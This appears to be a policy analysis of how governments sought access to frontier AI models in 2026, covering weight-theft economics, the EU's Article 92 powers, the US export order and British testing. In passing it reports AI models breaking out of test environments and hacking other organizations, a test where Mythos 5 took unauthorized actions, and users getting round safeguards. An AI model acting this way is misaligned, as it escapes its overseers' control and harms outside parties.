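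Anthropic described more than 100 security controls when it introduced its current security standard, mainly to stop skilled attackers who don't work for states. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Speed limits work well for weights because the files are large. If a model takes up a terabyte, a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to copy it, and someone might notice in that time. At the same speed, a thief could copy a firewall's source code in minutes.

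Insiders are harder to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that many people have access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that had copied a model would keep quiet. Some of the necessary security improvements, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

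Supervised testing on the developer's machines gives a hostile state little that it couldn't get by hacking, so a foreign ministry could fairly argue that this kind of access hardly matters if capable states can already break in. Handing over a copy of the model adds a risk, because it gives every other state another place to steal it from, the ministry's network. Government testers are also still improving their security. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced changes to how it secures its evaluations and said that work remained.

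### The vendor's decision when the loss is permanent

In the earlier example, the firewall maker earned $30 million by showing its source code and bore a fifth of the expected harm. The company therefore gained from agreeing, even though the total expected harm was greater than the gain.

Suppose instead that the company sells an AI model and the government wants a copy of the weights. The only difference is that a stolen model can't be patched. Say the firewall's $500 million of harm builds up evenly over the three months customers take to install a patch. The harm from the stolen model continues at the same rate until the model is obsolete, perhaps a year after the theft, for a total of $2 billion.

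| Amounts in millions of dollars | Firewall code | Copy of the weights | Supervised use of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse or theft | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Company's share | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Result for the company | +20 | −10 | +26 |
| Result for the company and everyone else | −20 | −170 | +10 |

The company now refuses to hand over a copy because its share of the expected harm exceeds its profit. It would agree if the chance of theft were below 7.5%, but the deal would benefit everyone combined only if the chance were below 1.5%. Between those figures, the company would accept a deal that harms others on balance. Supervised use would make the deal worthwhile for the company and for everyone combined if it cut the chance of theft to 1%, which is an assumed figure.

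The result also depends on how long the stolen model stays useful. If freely available models catch up in six months, the harm falls to $1 billion and the company's share of it to $20 million. The company would then hand over the copy because it would gain $10 million, even though everyone together would lose $70 million.

The company also has a reason to wait, because it can't take back its weights once it hands them over. If the $30 million arrives evenly over six years, refusing for one year costs $5 million. If a trustworthy enclave becomes available during that year, the company can then agree to supervised use and still come out $21 million ahead, assuming the risk stays the same.

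A developer might bear more than a fifth of the harm from a theft of its model's weights, because they are its main asset and a rival could use them to compete with it. That would make it more cautious about giving away copies. It has less reason to be careful about letting testers query the model with safeguards removed, because a tester who uses the model in an attack mostly harms other people and doesn't get the weights.

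## What happened when foreign governments sought access to AI models

In 2026 the European Union spent about five months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Britain tested the first version almost immediately but did not receive a later one before its release. In August the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained a legal power to demand access to models, but by early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information. The American government had let vendors decide whether to allow Russian code reviews, but this time it briefly took the decision away from Anthropic.

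Governments wanted these models for two purposes, defense and safety testing, which press reports often mix. A ministry might use a model defensively to find flaws in its own firewall, while a regulator might test whether the model would help an amateur break through it. Defense requires months of use with the model's hacking skills enabled. A safety test may take only a few weeks, but it is most useful before release and may require deeper access. A developer could reasonably agree to one and refuse the other.

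### Stalled talks and an offer to ENISA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before similar models became common. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's BSI had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test anything, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AISI had already run its safety tests.

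The Commission first made a safety argument. On April 17 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was discussing Anthropic's models, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported that he pointed to the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic had signed and which requires developers to assess and reduce risks.

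By May, European politicians were asking mainly for help with defense. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools, and asked that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Commission had met with the company four or five times without getting the model, and the US government opposed wider sharing on security grounds, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

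Anthropic may also have doubted that the EU could handle the model. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on AI models, was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a proven record. About 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Some of Kaspersky's visitors also lacked the skills to review its code, but Kaspersky could let them in anyway because they could do little harm in a reading room.

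OpenAI used the delay to present itself as the more helpful company. In May it offered the Commission access to a model that could find vulnerabilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure that European institutions and utilities were "properly defended" (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI was also sharing the model with the AI Office, which could in principle have tested the model's safety, but the company described the offer as help with defense.

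Anthropic made its own offer less than three weeks later. After a meeting in San Francisco on May 29, it invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would join Project Glasswing, so this offer was also for defensive use. But the two sides had not agreed on terms. A source close to the talks said they first needed a framework for "secure access" on the European side, Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

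heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays a Financial Times report that one open question was how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. Source-code reviews rarely raised this question, because the vendor showed its secrets and the visitor showed almost nothing. Defensive use of a hosted model exposes the customer as well. Suppose ENISA asks Mythos to search the software of a European customs agency. If the model runs on Anthropic's servers, the agency's code goes to an American company, and a list of unrepaired flaws comes back the same way. The company could receive a secret order from its own government, which is the danger that German officials saw in Kaspersky. The EU therefore had good reason to negotiate, even though each week of talks left its systems unchecked.

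### The American order of June 12

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, but with more safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, citing reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models worldwide.

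*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a few of the first testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older preview. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing its access because of the order. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably lost only an offer of access, since one of its officials had just confirmed that it had no active access and the terms were still unsettled.

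The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). All of them were American. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations for the time being, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners. The order had formally lasted 18 days, but the government still influenced which foreigners could use Mythos 5.

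HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to an advanced AI model. The United States had intervened much less over source code, where Congress only required vendors to disclose some foreign reviews to the Pentagon. Anthropic could only comply with the June order or challenge it in court, and it chose not to challenge it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue.

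The United States had also begun reviewing new models itself. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, and officials stress that taking part is voluntary. By late June the government had not published the procedures, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer that took part would be free to show the same model to another government. A cautious developer might ask Washington first anyway, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with almost no warning. At the G7, countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models, which would at least clarify who was eligible.

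### Access in September

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defense, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, so "testing" probably means trying out a tool rather than judging whether it is safe to sell. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

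OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because Astra was a public release that any agency could use by opening an account, while Anthropic never offered Mythos to the public. The Commission has not said whether ENISA received a special version of Astra with fewer safeguards, which would have been a real concession.

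It is hard to tell what finally got the EU its access. OpenAI's offer came shortly before Anthropic's, and the EU's new legal powers took effect shortly before the handover. By then, the American restrictions had also ended, and the two sides had had three months to agree on security. The Commission has not credited any of these factors. The order of events suggests that competition and political pressure helped produce Anthropic's offer in May, while the American restrictions and unsettled security terms delayed the access itself. The threat of legal action could have helped at either stage, since Regnier said in May that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once its powers began in August.

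The delay used up much of the model's defensive value. In April, the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* mentioned fears that models with freely downloadable weights could match Mythos within six months. On that forecast, ENISA would have had about a month to find and report flaws before any attacker could download a comparable tool, compared with six months for the companies that joined in April.

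The Commission and ENISA are writing a plan for access to advanced models in general. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could spare the EU another long negotiation over where a model may run and who can see the results.

### What Article 92 lets the Commission demand

ENISA got Mythos through a voluntary agreement. The Commission's legal power is in European Commission's *Article 92*, part of the EU's AI Act, and it covers safety. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds. It may suspect that the developer is breaking the Act and have too little information to decide, or it may want to investigate a "systemic risk", such as large-scale hacking, from one of the most powerful models. A request would go roughly as follows:

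1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. It consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.
4. The Commission's staff, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. The Commission does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous, because blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini put it in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

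The Act mentions only access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, is more specific. The European Commission may ask for access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, if the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

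On paper, this access goes far beyond what Microsoft, Kaspersky or Cisco offered visitors to their transparency centers. But it must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and "access to model weights" could mean supervised use on the developer's machines rather than receiving a copy.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. That would hide the test questions from the developer, but also stop it from noticing a dishonest expert who was distilling the model for a rival. To address this risk, the regulation requires experts to be independent of the developer, keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security.

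Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's articles on access and experts set a deadline for telling the developer about a flaw. The Commission is not a spy agency and has little reason to keep a jailbreak secret. Still, it could easily write a deadline into each request.

### Whether the power reaches Mythos

In the spring, press accounts described Europe as locked out. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. This was a fair description at the time, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules and the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market. CMS thought Anthropic could probably also rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release.

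Even then, the Commission might have been able to argue that the Act applied. Under its guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. The Commission could have made this argument if, for example, Anthropic had used Mythos to help run its European chatbot service.

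The argument for access became much stronger in the summer. Europeans could use Fable 5 from July 1, so the Commission could evaluate it from August 2. If the Commission asked for the access that Anthropic's employees have, it would presumably get the model without Fable's extra safeguards, which is more or less Mythos 5. The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released alongside a public Fable 5.1. Anthropic might reply that Fable and Mythos are separate products, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. But by September the EU had at least some means to compel a safety test.

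That description was still accurate for defensive use. Article 92 allows evaluations to check compliance and investigate risks, which does not cover searching a customs agency's software for flaws. ENISA would have needed Anthropic's agreement even if the AI Office had obtained the same model by order.

The Commission's power to require testing before a model's release, which AISI does by agreement, is also doubtful. The Next Web describes the power as covering evaluations before a model's release in the region, and the ability to keep a model off the market suggests something similar. But the research exemption suggests that the Commission cannot require such testing, and a developer would surely rely on it.

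### Information requests and possible investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests all concerned safety and legal compliance. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organizations.

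*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating the two companies over these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said, without naming the two companies, that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

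An information request gives the Commission documents but doesn't let it run the model. It may still lead to access, because one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that the information gathered is insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing.

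The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared that the administration would treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The threat of tariffs persuaded Malaysia to promise not to demand American source code. The EU is a much larger market and has made no such promise, but it may still hesitate to be the first to demand an American company's weights.

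### Britain and Mythos 5.1

AISI had the best access of any foreign body until September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had wanted to test the model's safety. British and European access depended heavily on which company made the model.

| Model | First release in 2026 | ENISA (defensive use) | AISI (safety tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
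| Claude Mythos Preview | April, selected partners | No access reported | Tested by mid-April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June, selected partners | From September | Tested by August |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, selected partners | No access as of September | No access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Within about a week | Tested before release |

The Financial Times also reported that comparable American organizations did get Mythos 5.1, and that British officials feared a protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government did not criticize the company, and said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

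Nobody has shown that the US government asked Anthropic to leave Britain out. The suspicion is reasonable, because the US government had cut off access for all foreigners three months earlier, and Anthropic reportedly offered it more early access to end that dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But OpenAI, which is subject to the same government, gave AISI its new model that same week. Anthropic may have been short of time, or unhappy with AISI's August report that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test, but there is no direct evidence for these explanations either.

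Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". His criticism has some basis, because Britain had no law like Article 92 to use if a company refused. Still, AISI got access to more models, and sooner, by being useful to developers than the EU did by threatening fines. AISI's approach works only as long as the developer wants the help and its home government doesn't object.

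### China's filing rules and India's permission rule

China has the clearest rule tying market access to model access. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the rule covers nearly every chatbot.

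The company does most of the testing itself. A 2024 technical standard, which a similar national standard has since replaced, required it to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many of their questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. During an inspection, the company must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

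This tests the model's safety only in a broad sense, because much of it concerns censorship, and it is unrelated to using the model for defense. It also involves less access than Article 92 can require, since the published rules rely on queries and documents and do not routinely make companies hand over weights. A rule that requires little access can still be very effective at keeping a product out of the market.

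China has not had to bargain with the leading American developers over these rules, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. OpenAI blocked Chinese developers in 2024, and Anthropic later excluded Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are based. Foreign companies that need a chatbot in China tend to use a local one. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would supply AI for iPhones sold in China, and Tesla chose models from DeepSeek and ByteDance for its cars there. China has plenty of domestic substitutes, as India did for security cameras.

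In March 2024, India's IT ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Investors and start-ups protested, a minister explained that the rule was meant for large platforms, and two weeks later a new advisory dropped the requirement. India never specified what access to the models officials would need to decide whether to grant permission. It had few models of its own to offer instead, and it backed down much faster than it had over telecom equipment.

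### Open-weight models as an alternative

In 2003 governments could tell Microsoft that they might switch to Linux, and Microsoft began showing them its source code. Governments might hope for similar bargaining power with the developers of closed AI models, because they can now download open-weight models, which anyone may run and study without the developer's permission.

The comparison works fairly well for defensive use. A ministry could run an open-weight model on its own computers to search its software for flaws without showing the code to an American company. The US government could not switch the model off, which became a considerable advantage after June 12. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open models. In Europe, the bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral, a French developer that has released many open-weight models, to prepare for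 AI-powered attacks.

But Linux could do most of what Windows did on a government server, while open-weight models were months behind Mythos when the EU wanted it. A lag of a few months matters a great deal for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, though it hardly matters for drafting letters. An open-weight model from China would also bring back the worry about backdoors, and inspecting the weights would not settle it. The ministry could at least run the model on a computer with no internet connection, whereas Kaspersky's antivirus software would be much less useful offline.

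Open-weight models are much less help to a regulator that asks for safety tests. The regulator wants to know whether the chatbot its citizens use is dangerous, and it can't learn that by testing a different model. It could block the closed model until the developer agreed to a test, and tell citizens to use an open one in the meantime. That threat becomes more believable as open models improve. But the regulator would then be sending people to models whose safeguards anyone can remove, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

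OpenAI gave the EU a better alternative to Anthropic than any open-weight model did, much as Linux had given governments an alternative to Microsoft. It offered a closed model of roughly the kind the Commission wanted while Anthropic was still holding meetings. But unlike Linux, OpenAI is an American company, and it limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request. A second American supplier therefore gives the EU some leverage over Anthropic but almost none over the US government.
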